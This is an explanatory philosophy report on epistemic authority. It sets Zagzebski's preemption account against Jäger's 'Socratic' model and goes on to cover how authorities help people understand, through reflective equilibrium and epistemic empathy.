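# Epistemic authority as help in understanding

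## What is an epistemic authority, and what can it give besides true beliefs?

An epistemic authority is a person or group in a much better position than you on some subject, so you have reason to rely on them when you want to know about it. "Epistemic" means related to knowledge and similar states, such as true belief and understanding. Doctors, schoolteachers and panels of climate scientists are all epistemic authorities for some people. The topic is part of social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people depend on one another for what they know. Linda Zagzebski's 2012 book *Epistemic Authority* shaped much of the current debate. Philosophers disagree about how far people should defer to an authority and what an authority is supposed to do for the people who rely on it.

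### Authority as a relation

Christoph Jäger's overview *Epistemic Authority* (2022), which shares its title with Zagzebski's book, starts with a layperson who asks a virologist about the Covid-19 pandemic. The virologist collects and interprets genetic data on the virus, builds models of how it spreads and checks her results against those of other specialists. The layperson does none of this. It would be odd for him to treat her opinion as equal to his own, and except in special cases it is rational for him to give it extra weight.

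Jäger defines epistemic authority as relative to a person, a subject, a time, and the good that the person seeks. A virologist, for example, may have nothing to teach a plumber about pipes. If a doctor whose advice has always been sound tells you one day to take 4,000 pills, you should stop treating her as your medical authority. The good sought matters because one specialist may know more facts while another has the better understanding.

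Whether someone is an epistemic authority depends largely on who is asking, so it does not take much to be an authority for somebody. Michel Croce, in *Expert-Oriented Abilities vs. Novice-Oriented Abilities*, gives the example of a student who has taken one undergraduate course on contemporary literature from northern Europe. She is an authority for a friend who knows nothing about Baltic writers, but nobody would call her an expert, since being an expert depends less on who is asking.

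The gap between the two parties must still be substantial. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time is not normally an authority for someone who is right 78 percent of the time. A very wide gap also causes problems, as Jäger notes, because specialists rely on background knowledge and technical vocabulary that outsiders cannot follow. The outsider may be a layperson, who has no competence in the subject and perhaps no wish to acquire any, or a novice, who is trying to become competent.

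Jäger considers whether an authority must actually be better placed than the outsider or only be believed to be. On the most permissive definition, which can be called believed authority, A is an authority for S if and only if S believes A to be in a substantially better position on the subject to get the good in question. This fits how people behave, since they follow whoever they take to know better. But it also counts charlatans as authorities. A healer with no medical knowledge is an authority for every patient who trusts him, and two people who look up to each other are each other's authority.

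A is an actual authority for S (Jäger's phrase is "de facto") if she really is much better placed than S, whether or not S has noticed. This excludes the healer. It also rules out mutual authority, since two people cannot both be well ahead of each other on the same subject, in the same respect and at the same time. But people who need an authority cannot make use of one whom nobody has noticed.

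Jäger therefore combines the two, requiring that S truly believes that A is much better placed. For A to be a recognised authority in his fuller sense, S must also truly believe that A is able and prepared to help S reach S's own epistemic goals, and A must have that ability because of her better position. A brilliant virologist who cannot or will not explain anything to outsiders is an actual authority but does not meet this further requirement, which takes skill in communicating and teaching as well as competence in the subject. Jäger thinks definitions that require real superiority are better, though he admits that they do nothing about the practical problem that people often pick the wrong authorities.

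### Zagzebski's account and preemption

Zagzebski's book defines an epistemic authority differently, as "someone who does what I would do if I were more conscientious" or otherwise better at what conscientiousness aims at, namely getting the truth. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski 2017) explains being conscientious as using one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. The authority is something like an improved version of yourself on a given subject, and you let her stand in for you.

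In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) held that it is reasonable to believe what an authority believes if either of two conditions is met. The first is that you judge conscientiously that you are more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work the matter out yourself. The second is that you judge that the authority's belief is more likely to survive your own careful reflection than one you reach alone. Zagzebski includes the second condition because she thinks nobody can step outside their own mind and compare a belief with the world, so the only test of truth anyone has is whether a belief survives reflection, now and in the future.

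She modelled both conditions on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's work on political authority. Raz held that authorities perform a service. People already have reasons for acting one way or another, and an authority is legitimate when its directives help them comply with those reasons better than they would by weighing the reasons themselves.

Taking over an authority's belief because she holds it, without taking over her reasons, is called belief transfer. Zagzebski asks for something stronger, which she calls preemption. The fact that the authority believes something is a reason to believe it that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". In an example of Croce's, a patient asks his doctor for something for his cough, and she tells him that acid reflux is causing it and that he needs to treat the reflux. If he had reasons for blaming a cold, then according to Zagzebski he should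 now let the doctor's judgment settle the question in their place. Zagzebski wrote in reply to reviewers that preempted reasons do not disappear, and that they go on supporting other beliefs outside the doctor's field.

The main argument for preemption, which Zagzebski also took from Raz, concerns track records. The authority gets questions of the relevant kind right more often than you do. If you always adopt her view, your error rate falls to hers, but it stays higher if you overrule her whenever your own reasons strike you as good. Suppose a doctor is right on 90 percent of a run of yes-or-no questions and her patient on 60 percent, and their mistakes are unconnected. Out of 100 questions, they will disagree on 42, and the doctor will be right on 36 of those. Overruling her helps the patient only if he can pick out the other six.

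Someone who consults an authority sometimes has evidence that the authority lacks. Croce imagines someone without his glasses who hears what he takes to be the song of a red cardinal. He asks his sister, who can see the bird and tells him that it is a red cardinal, but she doesn't know what the song sounds like. Her word and the song together support the belief better than her word alone, so he would be mistaken to stop relying on the song.

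Arnon Keren raised a further complication. Raz was writing about action, where a person either does a thing or does not, but a believer can also suspend judgment. If the patient believed only what he and the doctor agreed on, he would be wrong on 4 questions in 100, while the doctor would be wrong on 10. Zagzebski answered that the doctor can suspend judgment too and advise her patient to do the same. Croce objects that, on the same numbers, the cautious patient ends up with 54 true beliefs when he could have had 90, which is a worse result for anyone who cares about finding truths as much as about avoiding errors.

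That seems right, and it makes the track record a good argument for *following* the doctor, but a weaker one for *replacing* one's own reasons. A patient who added the doctor's word to his own reasons, and weighted each according to its record, would also side with her in all 42 disagreements.

This account does not require an authority to help anyone on purpose. One of Zagzebski's examples is following a group of people to a lecture because they evidently know where the room is. They have not told you anything and may not know that you are behind them. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, doubts that this counts as authority. He points out that political authorities in Raz's theory issue directives, and that copying a neighbour's gardening techniques is not obeying the neighbour. Zagzebski does treat telling as a separate and stronger form of authority.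 The people you follow to the lecture would fail Jäger's requirement that an authority be prepared to help, but they still give you a true belief, which is what Zagzebski's definition is about.

### What understanding adds

The virologist can offer more than directions to a lecture room. She sees how facts about the virus relate to one another, and a person might come to her for some of that understanding. Jäger describes understanding as grasping systematic connections among the elements of a complex whole. Grasping these connections means seeing them for oneself, which goes beyond having the information.

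You can know a single fact without understanding much about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of opening your eyes and knowing that it is raining, though you may know very little about why or about when it will stop. Understanding usually involves linking one thing to another, even in simple cases. You understand why your coffee spilled when you connect the spill with your knee jostling the table.

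Understanding *why* something is so, as in the coffee case, concerns one fact and its explanation. It takes more than hearing the correct cause. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026) repeats a standard case in which a child learns from others that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child can pass this on but cannot explain how faulty wiring would start a fire. Many philosophers would say that the child knows why the fire happened but does not yet understand why.

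Understanding a subject, such as politics or meteorology, involves a whole body of information. Philosophers call this "objectual" understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* contrasts it with the state of a student who memorises facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but understands very little. In *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, Kelp (2017) gives a more extreme case, in which someone knows everything there is to know about a phenomenon but learned each fact from a different informant and has never put the facts together. This person has hardly any understanding of the phenomenon. Kelp still thinks that understanding is knowledge, provided the knowledge is well connected. Even on that view, an authority could pass on every fact she knows without doing the most important thing, which is helping her listener connect them.

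Understanding also comes in degrees. Wei observes that a child who explains the Earth's orbit by the pull of the Sun's gravity would pass in a classroom but not in an undergraduate astrophysics seminar. A student who does well in the seminar might in turn disappoint a panel of experts. The child and the student can both have some understanding, even though others understand more.

Understanding something better may not always mean gaining true beliefs. *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross 2021) discusses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's example of an eight-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, this is false, because humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. Yet the child is plainly better off than one who thinks that humans evolved from butterflies. Elgin infers that a false belief can be central to someone's understanding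 if it is true enough for the purpose. Ross disagrees, and credits the improvement to true beliefs that a learner can recover from the false one. If Elgin is right, a good teacher will sometimes help a child understand by telling her something untrue, which would be hard to defend if the teacher's only job were to pass on true beliefs.

Croce holds that one person's understanding of a subject can be better than another's in breadth, depth and significance. He takes these three dimensions from Elgin's *Understanding and The Facts* (2007).

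A person has *broader* understanding when she can fit a belief into a more comprehensive set of beliefs about the subject. Croce's example is a student who believes that George W. Bush sent troops to Iraq to depose Saddam Hussein. His history professor shares that belief but also believes that Iraq's oil wells were a motive, so the professor can see why the war looked profitable.

*Depth* is how closely the beliefs are connected. Two patients may both know that a vaccine trains the body to recognise a protein on the surface of a virus, that this protein changes as the virus mutates, and that doctors recommend an updated vaccine. If one patient holds these as three separate facts and the other sees that the first two explain the recommendation, the second has the deeper understanding.

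*Significance* involves appreciating how much a truth matters, not just recognising that it is true. Two people may read the same report on a new variant and learn about the same thirty mutations, while only one realises that the mutation where antibodies attach is the one to worry about.

Croce rejects the suggestion that all this still amounts to having more true beliefs, although his history example does not help him much, since the student does learn one more fact. Depth is harder to reduce to extra true beliefs. The less perceptive patient could accept on trust that the recommendation follows from the other two facts, as a fourth piece of information no better connected than the first three. He would then have every belief that the other patient has, but only she could tell a friend whether a virus that never mutates would need updated vaccines too.

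On Croce's reading, Zagzebski takes no stand on whether her account extends from belief to understanding, and Jäger argues that preemption serves understanding badly. His own definition of a recognised authority ties her role to the goals of the person who relies on her, and those goals differ. A patient who wants to know which pill to take needs only a true belief about it. Another patient may want to understand why she should take that pill and no other. The same true belief doesn't give her that understanding, so she is in roughly the same position as the child in the faulty wiring example. Has an authority done her job if she gives people only true beliefs?

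## What is a Socratic authority?

Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, argued that an authority who gives people only true beliefs has often not done the more important part of her job. He was responding to Zagzebski's book and called her approach "Hobbesian", after Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted subjects to submit to a sovereign's judgment. Jäger prefers a "Socratic" approach, in which an authority gives people beliefs to adopt and also helps them work out how good their own reasons are.

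### Giving up good reasons

Suppose you see what looks like a red cardinal in a tree, but you aren't sure. You ask a passing ornithologist, and she confirms that it is a red cardinal. Preemption now requires you to believe this only because she does, and no longer because of what you saw. That seems odd, because you saw correctly, and her answer is evidence that you did.

Jäger calls this the problem of "unhinging proper bases". The basis of a belief is the reason for which someone holds it, not just any reason he has for it. *Epistemic Authority, Autonomy, and Humility* (Popowicz 2019) quotes Jäger's definition, on which a belief is properly based on some ground if and only if the person holds it on that ground and also believes, truly and rationally, that the ground gives it enough support. Belief comes in degrees here, so a quick look through the branches can be a proper basis for being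 fairly confident.

Preemption requires you to detach the belief from that basis. Jäger objects that this makes your position worse, since a belief with one support is less stable than a belief with two. He also objects that it may be psychologically impossible. On Zagzebski's view, you are supposed to remember what you saw and still think it was a good reason, but not let it support your belief. Jäger writes that if someone asked him to do this, he "would not know how to proceed".

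According to Croce, Zagzebski replied in 2016 that you cannot have seen anything about the bird that the ornithologist has not already noticed, so your glimpse only seems to make the belief better justified. She answered the psychological complaint by saying that preemption is a thesis about what is rational, whether or not people can manage it in a given case.

The answer about psychology is fair but limited. People find it hard to disregard money they have already spent on a failing project, but spending more because of it is still irrational. The answer about the glimpse assumes that the ornithologist took in everything you saw and interpreted it at least as well as you did. If she did, her verdict already reflects whatever evidence your glimpse provided, and adding your glimpse would count that evidence twice.

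Croce designed his case of the man and his sister to remove this assumption, since her reasons never included the song he heard. Suppose that, starting from even odds, her word alone would justify 95 percent confidence that the bird was a red cardinal, and that he was three times as likely to hear that song if it was a red cardinal as if it was not. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, he can be about 98 percent confident by using both. Croce concludes that preemption is rational only when you disagree with the authority, or when you agree with her and are entitled to suppose that her reasons include yours.

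It is often hard to tell whether they do. Jäger's handbook chapter retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who once trained as a pilot. His instructor asked him to plan a long flight, and after careful calculations Bocheński proposed to pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. The instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense. He said 5,500 feet was enough, named a different route, and got into his plane without explaining. Bocheński followed him. Jäger thinks the story suggests that the instructor had not considered the calculations and that they were good. Following the instructor was probably still sensible, but Bocheński had no reason to treat his own work as worthless, since he would have needed it if cloud had closed the lower route.

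Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann offer a stronger defence of preemption, in a limited form. They argue that an authority's belief gives a layperson an "undercutting defeater", which is a reason to think that his evidence does not support what he took it to support. If a wall looks red and you learn that a red lamp is shining on it, you have an undercutting defeater. The wall may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a good reason to think it is. Similarly, learning what an authority believes typically gives you reason to think that someone has evaluated your evidence better than you did, so you should no longer rely on it directly.

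This explains why a layperson's reasons might drop out, whereas Zagzebski mostly points to the better results of dropping them. But the explanation works only if the authority has evaluated the layperson's evidence. Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. A layperson looks up on a clear evening and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann accept that he should give weight to what he sees. They explain that when a layperson has a method as good as the authority's, the question no longer falls within her domain. Jäger objects that, by the same reasoning, the astronomer would lose her authority on the question if the layperson did see the comet and so confirmed her prediction.

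They could reply that she loses it only on whether the comet is visible that evening, which is no great loss. But then the layperson has to judge, one question at a time, whether his own methods are as good as hers. To do that he has to assess what his reasons are worth, and preemption was attractive because it spared him this.

Defenders of preemption also say that if you keep using your own reasons after hearing from an authority, you will count them twice. Jäger answers that if you learn that the authority holds the belief partly because of your reason, you have learned something new, namely that a competent judge finds that reason a good one. This seems right, though it does not show that you should be more confident than the authority is. How confident to be is a separate question from what to base that confidence on. Where the ornithologist's evidence includes yours, Zagzebski's reply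 is a good answer to the first question, but it gives you no reason to stop basing your belief partly on what you saw.

### Authorities who disagree or change their minds

Jäger raises two further problems for the Hobbesian approach. The first is that authorities disagree. Suppose a patient is inclined to think that he needs an operation. One surgeon agrees, but another, whom he trusts just as much, does not. Preemption requires him to replace his reasons with an authority's belief, but it does not determine which one. He could suspend judgment, but then he would be following neither surgeon.

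Zagzebski replied that the point of having an authority is that she does the work you would do yourself if you had the time and the skill. If you have chosen a financial adviser, it need not matter that other advisers would say something else. Popowicz objects that leaving things to an adviser may be practical for a busy person, but that is not evidence that the adviser is right. Zagzebski's reply also doesn't help the patient choose between the two surgeons.

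The other problem arises when an authority changes her mind. Imagine a patient who thinks he has an allergy because his symptoms return every spring. His doctor tells him it is an infection, and he believes her. A month later she decides it is an allergy after all, because the symptoms return every spring. According to preemption, he should go back to his old belief, but only because she now holds it. He may not base it on the pattern he noticed before she did.

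According to Popowicz, Zagzebski answered that in some fields, such as medicine, people do best to follow authoritative opinion as it changes. In religion and philosophy, they may do better to suspend judgment until they can expect an authority's opinion to survive their own later reflection. This puzzles Popowicz, because preemption was supposed to spare people from deciding case by case whether to adopt an authority's latest opinion. The reply also does not address Jäger's complaint, because the patient can follow every change in his doctor's opinion and still have no good answer to why he may not use the pattern himself.

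### The weight of reasons

The objections so far concern only whether people end up with well-supported beliefs. Jäger's positive proposal starts from cases where people want understanding. He argues that in philosophy, politics, religion and scientific research, someone who disagrees with an authority usually wants to understand the subject rather than to have a better track record.

Croce illustrates this with a man who thinks that tuna tartare is baked for half an hour. A chef tells him that it is not. If he only adopts her belief, he knows one thing not to do but still cannot make the dish. He needs to learn that tuna tartare is raw tuna, cut into small strips or cubes and served with a sauce or a salad. The example is a little too easy, because he could also take each of these facts on the chef's word, and the understanding Jäger has in mind is harder to get that way.

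Jäger proposes that a person understands a subject to the degree that she is aware of "the relative epistemic weight of the total available reasons" that bear on it. Suppose two people can list the same ten arguments about raising the minimum wage. If only one can tell which arguments are strong, which are weak and which depend on others, she understands the issue better. As Popowicz notes, Jäger means this as an account of one type of understanding. It fits contested questions better than it fits understanding a recipe or why some coffee spilled, where there may be few competing reasons to weigh.

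A Socratic authority is someone who can help with this. Jäger's definition, from the same 2016 paper, has three parts:

- She has a higher ratio of true to false beliefs in the domain than the person who consults her.
- She has better methodological skills and insights, so that she can properly assess evidence, reasons and ways of investigating.
- She is able to communicate these insights to others.

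The last two set her apart from a merely reliable source. She gives people what Jäger calls higher-order reasons, reasons about how much other reasons count. Suppose someone doubts a vaccine because his neighbour caught the disease after having it. A virologist could just tell him that the vaccine works. She could also point out that a vaccine which prevents nine cases in ten will still leave some vaccinated people ill, so one sick neighbour is very weak evidence against it. She would then be helping him judge how much weight to give something he already knew, though her point does not by itself show that the vaccine works. He can use it again the next time he hears such a story.

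Popowicz points out a gap in this account. Jäger says that a Socratic authority will *typically* enable people to see what was right and wrong in their own reasoning, so sometimes she will try and fail. Someone who cannot follow her explanation must then either take her word or weigh reasons that he only half understands. If he weighs them, he may overrule her, and Zagzebski's track record argument applies to him in full, so he could end up further from the truth than if he had understood nothing.

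Jäger can accept this. In his handbook chapter, he counts himself among the moderate critics of preemption, who think it can be appropriate when a person is completely clueless and knows that the authority is highly reliable. They reject Zagzebski's claim that preemption is part of what it means to treat someone as an authority. On that reading, the Socratic approach leaves a place for deference but describes something better that people can have when both sides have enough time, skill and interest. Croce accordingly treats Socratic authority as a special model of epistemic authority, not a complete account of it.

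Popowicz's deeper worry is that the account may not explain *authority* at all. A good explainer helps you think, but it isn't obvious why that should give her any say over what you believe. He suggests that the second part of Jäger's definition provides the answer. If she is better than you at judging which reasons are good, that gives you a reason to let her correct you, even before you see why she is right.

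### What a good teacher wants

Jäger's handbook chapter supports the Socratic approach by considering the authority's perspective. Schoolteachers and university professors are among the clearest examples of epistemic authorities. At least in many situations, they want their pupils to see where they went wrong and why, and where they were right, rather than replace all their own reasons with the teacher's opinion.

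A pupil might think that summer is hot because the Earth is then closer to the Sun. His teacher could tell him that the cause is the tilt of the Earth's axis, and he could drop his own reason and believe her. Or she could ask him why January is cold in London and hot in Sydney. He would then see that distance cannot be the main cause, though he was right that a planet gets more heat when it is closer to the Sun. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies by only about 3 percent, too little to outweigh the tilt. If he had dropped his reason altogether, he would struggle to understand the seasons on Mars, whose distance from the Sun varies much more and affects them markedly.

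A classroom is a favourable case for Jäger because pupils are novices and the teacher's job is to help them. We can't draw conclusions from it about a doctor who has ten minutes for each patient. Still, if treating someone as an authority involved preemption by definition, a pupil who held on to his good reasons would be failing to treat his teacher as an authority, and few teachers would see it that way.

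Some numbers show what the pupil gains. The example is this report's own and not Jäger's. A history pupil is trying to decide whether an old letter is genuine or a forgery, and she starts from even odds. She has three independent reasons:

- The handwriting matches a known sample, which is four times as likely if the letter is genuine.
- The paper is the right age, which is twice as likely if the letter is genuine.
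- One of the words looks too modern, which she thinks is only a quarter as likely if the letter is genuine.

These figures are called likelihood ratios, and when the reasons are independent, you can multiply the starting odds by each ratio. This gives 1 × 4 × 2 × ¼ = 2, or odds of two to one that the letter is genuine. Her credence, or degree of confidence from 0 to 1, is therefore 0.67.

Her teacher then shows her that the word was already common when the letter was supposedly written. The third reason is therefore worthless, and its ratio should be 1, not ¼. This raises the odds to eight to one and the pupil's credence to 0.89. A second pupil hears that the teacher's credence is 0.89 and copies it. The two pupils are now equally confident and equally likely to be right.

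Later, someone discovers that the handwriting sample was a forgery. The first pupil removes the factor of 4, which leaves odds of two to one, and her credence falls back to 0.67. The second pupil hears the same news but cannot tell whether to change his credence, or by how much. If the teacher never relied on the handwriting, he should stay at 0.89. If she gave it a ratio of 4, he should drop to 0.67, and if her whole case depended on it, he should drop to 0.5.

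Zagzebski could reply that the second pupil should ask the teacher again, and if she is in the next room he has lost very little. Zagzebski could also point out that preempted reasons do not disappear, so a pupil who had his own can return to them. But suppose the second pupil began with the same three reasons as the first and set them aside when he copied the teacher. Without the handwriting, he has only the paper and the suspicious word, which he still thinks counts against the letter. His odds that the letter is genuine are 2 × ¼, or one to two, and his credence is 0.33. He now thinks the letter is probably a forgery, because he kept his reasons but nobody corrected them.

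The example assumes that the teacher can put everything she knows into words. But she may have handled hundreds of such letters and be 97 percent sure of this one for reasons she cannot fully explain. A pupil who used only the reasons she understood would then be less confident than she should be. The pupil does best to give weight to the teacher's judgment and also learn what she can of the reasons behind it. This is close to Jäger's own position, since on his account a Socratic authority both motivates people to adopt her beliefs and helps them sort out their reasons.

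### Was Socrates a Socratic authority?

Jäger named his account after Socrates, who said that he knew very little. Jarczewski (2026) stresses in *Socratic Wisdom* that Socrates' wisdom and ignorance were connected. In Plato's *Apology*, his wisdom consists in recognising his ignorance, and in the *Theaetetus* he compares himself to a barren midwife who helps others give birth to ideas but has no wisdom of her own. This fits badly with a definition that requires a Socratic authority to be better than others at getting the truth.

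Whether Socrates fits Jäger's definition of an authority depends on how one measures success. The definition mentions a higher *ratio* of true to false beliefs. Suppose Socrates has ten beliefs about courage, nine of them true, while a general has a hundred, seventy of them true. Socrates has the better ratio, but the general has far more true beliefs. Jäger also says that an authority succeeds more often in attaining the truth, and by that measure the general seems to do better. The ratio alone is not a good test, since anyone could pass it by holding one safe opinion and no others.

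Distinguishing true belief from knowledge might also help. Socrates denies that he *knows* what courage or piety is, but he could have many true beliefs about them. Scholars disagree about how many he needs for his method of questioning people until they contradict themselves. In the *Euthyphro*, for example, a man says that the pious is whatever the gods love, and then admits that the gods disagree about what to love, so the same act would be both pious and impious. A contradiction shows that at least one of his beliefs is false, but not which one. According to *Socratic philosophizing* (2020), many commentators have asked how Socrates can then hope to refute anyone's thesis, and one suggestion is that he uses premises he thinks are true. If so, he needs at least some true beliefs to help.

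In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates is much closer to an ordinary teacher. He asks an enslaved boy how to draw a square with twice the area of a given one, whose sides are two feet long. The boy first suggests doubling the sides. Socrates gets him to see that this makes the area four times as large, and that sides of three feet don't work either. After more questions, the boy finds that he should build the new square on the diagonal of the old one. He reaches the right answer and also sees what was wrong with his earlier ones. Socrates meets every part of Jäger's definition here, but he also knows the geometry.

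Croce considers softening the truth requirement. He suggests that a Socratic authority might need a better record only on the beliefs that are *central* to a subject. This would help an expert who is vague about details qualify, but it does not help much with Socrates, who claims to be ignorant about the central questions, such as what courage is.

Jäger's own view seems to have moved further. In *The social fabric of understanding*, Jäger and Malfatti (2020) say that an authority may have more evidence or factual information than others, but they emphasize that she is more conscientious or more reliable in handling evidence. In the handbook chapter, Jäger says that Socratic authorities may, like Plato's Socrates, lack "first-order" knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject itself rather than of how to assess the reasons. They can still introduce people to new reasons and show them how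 to rearrange their old ones.

The later view is better, and Socrates is not the only case that supports it. A doctoral supervisor often does not know the answer to her student's research question, since otherwise there would be little point in researching it. She can still tell him that his sample is too small or that one of his arguments assumes what it is meant to prove. Similarly, the teacher in the letter example only had to know when a certain word came into use, and did not need an opinion on whether the letter was genuine.

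A Socratic authority can improve people's understanding of the reasons bearing on a question without knowing the answer, but only if she is right about how much weight those reasons carry. A clever speaker can also rearrange people's reasons and leave them with a well-connected set of false beliefs. To rule him out, the account must still require true beliefs of some kind, and the natural candidates are beliefs about what supports what.

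Jarczewski thinks that even this misses what was most valuable about Socrates. He distinguishes three roles that Socrates played. As a debunker, he exposed people who only seemed to know things. As a midwife, he helped people reach knowledge through their own thinking. As a mentor, he trained them to inquire without him, which Jarczewski regards as his most significant contribution. After his conversation with Socrates, the young Theaetetus goes on to take part in another philosophical dialogue, in the *Sophist*, with a visitor from Elea. He has gained an ability that he would have even if he had not come to understand any particular subject better. Jäger's definition includes insight into methods of investigation, so it can partly accommodate the mentor, but it measures success by how well people understand the topic under discussion.

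Pettersson and Remes (2025), in *Socrates and Conflicting Epistemic Requirements*, find two conflicting demands in Plato's Socratic dialogues. Socrates sometimes says that non-experts must think for themselves, and at other times suggests that they must defer to the expert. In the *Crito*, he says that a man in training should listen to the one doctor or trainer who understands the matter and ignore what everybody else thinks.

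## How does an authority help someone understand?

The man in training in the *Crito* can follow his doctor's advice without knowing why it is good. Jäger and Malfatti try to explain how an authority can give people understanding as well as advice. They start from Elgin's view that a person understands a subject when the things she accepts about it support one another. An authority helps by finding where those things don't support one another and showing the person what to change.

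### Reflective equilibrium

Anyone who thinks about a subject brings to it a system that includes beliefs, methods of finding things out, standards for good evidence, and goals. A gardener who wants to know why her tomatoes split may believe that strong sun is to blame, rely on what her neighbours tell her, and think that one summer's crop is enough evidence to settle the question. In *Education and the Advancement of Understanding*, Elgin (1999) calls it "slightly silly" to list the facts every fourth-grader should know, because methods and standards matter just as much.

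Suppose the tomatoes also split in a cloudy, wet August. The gardener could give up her belief about the sun, or restrict it to the plants in her greenhouse. She could also decide that one summer was too little evidence, which would change a standard and cast doubt on other beliefs. If she keeps adjusting until her beliefs, methods, standards and goals support one another, and she can see on reflection that they do, she has reached *reflective equilibrium*. Nelson Goodman described this kind of adjustment for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls named it in 1971, when he applied it to ethics. Elgin extends it to understanding in general.

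Elgin lets people start with whatever they are inclined to accept, including prejudices and superstitions. The adjustments are supposed to remove these. Consistency is necessary but not enough. For example, the gardener's beliefs about tomatoes are consistent with her beliefs about tax law, but neither set supports the other.

In *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*, Baumberger and Brun add three requirements. The system must serve the person's goals, for example by being simple enough to use. She must be able to explain why she dropped any of the views she started with, because otherwise she may have changed the subject without noticing. And some of what she accepts must be credible for reasons other than how well it fits the rest, perhaps because she saw it herself.

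### Balanced and unbalanced systems

Jäger and Malfatti distinguish whether a person's system of beliefs is in balance from whether the person thinks it is. Suppose a woman knows that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics do not work on viruses, but also believes that antibiotics cured her last cold. These beliefs do not fit together. Her brother, whose beliefs do, knows the same facts about viruses and also knows that when their father had flu, he took antibiotics because he had also caught bacterial pneumonia. Each sibling may be right about the state of their own system, wrong about it, or have no view, which gives six possible combinations.

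| State | Example | What an authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective imbalance | The sister notices the clash but doesn't know which belief to give up. | Help her choose, for instance by telling her that colds usually clear up on their own. |
| Unreflective imbalance | She has never compared the beliefs. | Point out the clash and help her resolve it. |
| Illusion of balance | She is sure that the beliefs fit. | Show her that they don't. |
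| Reflective balance | The brother sees that his beliefs fit. | Test them or add to them. |
| Unreflective balance | He has never considered whether they fit. | Show him how they are connected. |
| Illusion of imbalance | He thinks his father's prescription contradicts what he knows about viruses. | Show him that it doesn't. |

The antibiotics example is not Jäger and Malfatti's. They describe an authority's help only for reflective imbalance and the illusion of balance. The illusion of imbalance also matters, because a person can damage a good system by trying to repair it, as the brother would if he decided that antibiotics work on flu after all.

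### The flamingos at Lake Constance

Jäger and Malfatti's main example is a case of reflective imbalance. Someone walking along the Swiss shore of Lake Constance in December sees what looks like a flock of wild flamingos. He has good reason to believe that no wild flamingos live in Switzerland, or anywhere else so far north in Europe. He guesses the birds escaped from a nearby zoo and calls the local ornithological society to ask.

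The ornithologist tells him he is right that wild flamingos had never lived at the lake before. But his guess is wrong, because the birds have no tags and there is no zoo nearby. A wild flock has settled there this winter, and her society's experts think climate change explains it, because winters at the lake are much milder than they used to be.

The caller had assumed that the lake was too cold for flamingos and had no suitable food for them. This supported his belief that they did not live there and made the zoo seem the most likely explanation. Once he corrects the assumption, he can restrict his old belief to the years before the flock arrived instead of rejecting it entirely. He can also connect the flamingos with what he already knew about climate change, which he had no reason to do before.

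If the ornithologist had said only that the flamingos were wild, the caller would have gained a true belief, but his beliefs as a whole would have fit together less well than before he called. His guess about the zoo had at least reconciled the birds with everything else he believed, and he would have had no other explanation to replace it.

### Euthyphro and the illusion of balance

The caller asked for help because he knew that something did not fit, but people under an illusion of balance have no reason to ask. When Euthyphro meets Socrates, for example, he is prosecuting his own father for murder and is certain that he knows what piety is. Socrates shows him that his definition contradicts what he believes about the gods' disagreements. His other definitions fail too, and he eventually complains that his arguments "turn round and walk away from us".

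Socrates shows Euthyphro that his definition of piety and his stories about the gods cannot both be true, but does not give him a new belief about piety. This moves Euthyphro from an illusion of balance among his beliefs towards reflective imbalance. Jäger and Malfatti count this as help, since people do not repair a system of beliefs they think is sound. Euthyphro has also learned something about which of his beliefs support or conflict with each other.

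It is less clear that Euthyphro ends up better off. He leaves with a promise to continue another time, and he might return to his old view. The ornithologist corrected an assumption and offered a better one in the same phone call, but Euthyphro still has to find a better view, which is harder.

### Epistemic empathy

The ornithologist worked out from a few remarks that the caller thought the lake was too cold for flamingos, and that she did not need to explain climate change to him. She used what Jäger and Malfatti call *epistemic empathy*, the ability to put oneself in another person's epistemic position, inspect part of it, and so learn how the world looks from there. An authority with this ability can grasp what someone believes, what he thinks supports what, and which methods, standards and goals he has.

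Epistemic empathy does not require agreement. The ornithologist can follow the caller's reasoning about the zoo without believing that the birds came from one, much as a historian can follow a theory she knows to be false. The ornithologist also has to keep her own view in mind so she can compare it with the caller's.

This kind of empathy doesn't require sharing anyone's feelings either. In Umberto Eco's novel *The Name of the Rose*, the friar William of Baskerville regularly anticipates his pupil Adso's mistaken hypotheses and guides him past them. Jäger and Malfatti remark that William is less perceptive about Adso's love affair. Both kinds of empathy can fail. If you feel sad for a neighbour whose partner has left, but she is delighted, you are not empathising with her. An expert who corrects a mistake that her listener never made fails in a similar way.

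Epistemic empathy can be *local* or *extended*, depending on how many areas of a person's system the authority grasps, and *shallow* or *deep*, depending on how much she grasps within an area. A doctor has deep but local empathy if she knows exactly why her patient keeps stopping his blood pressure pills (he thinks he needs them only when he feels ill) but knows nothing about his other views. An old friend who knows roughly what the patient thinks about most things has extended but shallow empathy.

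The authority does not need to grasp the whole system. Jäger and Malfatti compare her to an experienced farmer who visits a vast network of rice terraces, many of them dry. She has little time, but she has maps and can judge which blocked channel would water the most land if opened. Similarly, a doctor could tell her patient that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. He would then have reason to change his mind about when to take his pills and about whether his brother, who feels fine, should have a check-up.

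A specialist who knows far more than the person she is helping may be unable to work out how things look to someone without her training. Jäger and Malfatti add that some perspectives depend on experiences that other people cannot fully share. A doctor who has never had chronic pain may misjudge why a patient with chronic pain distrusts her advice, even if she listens carefully.

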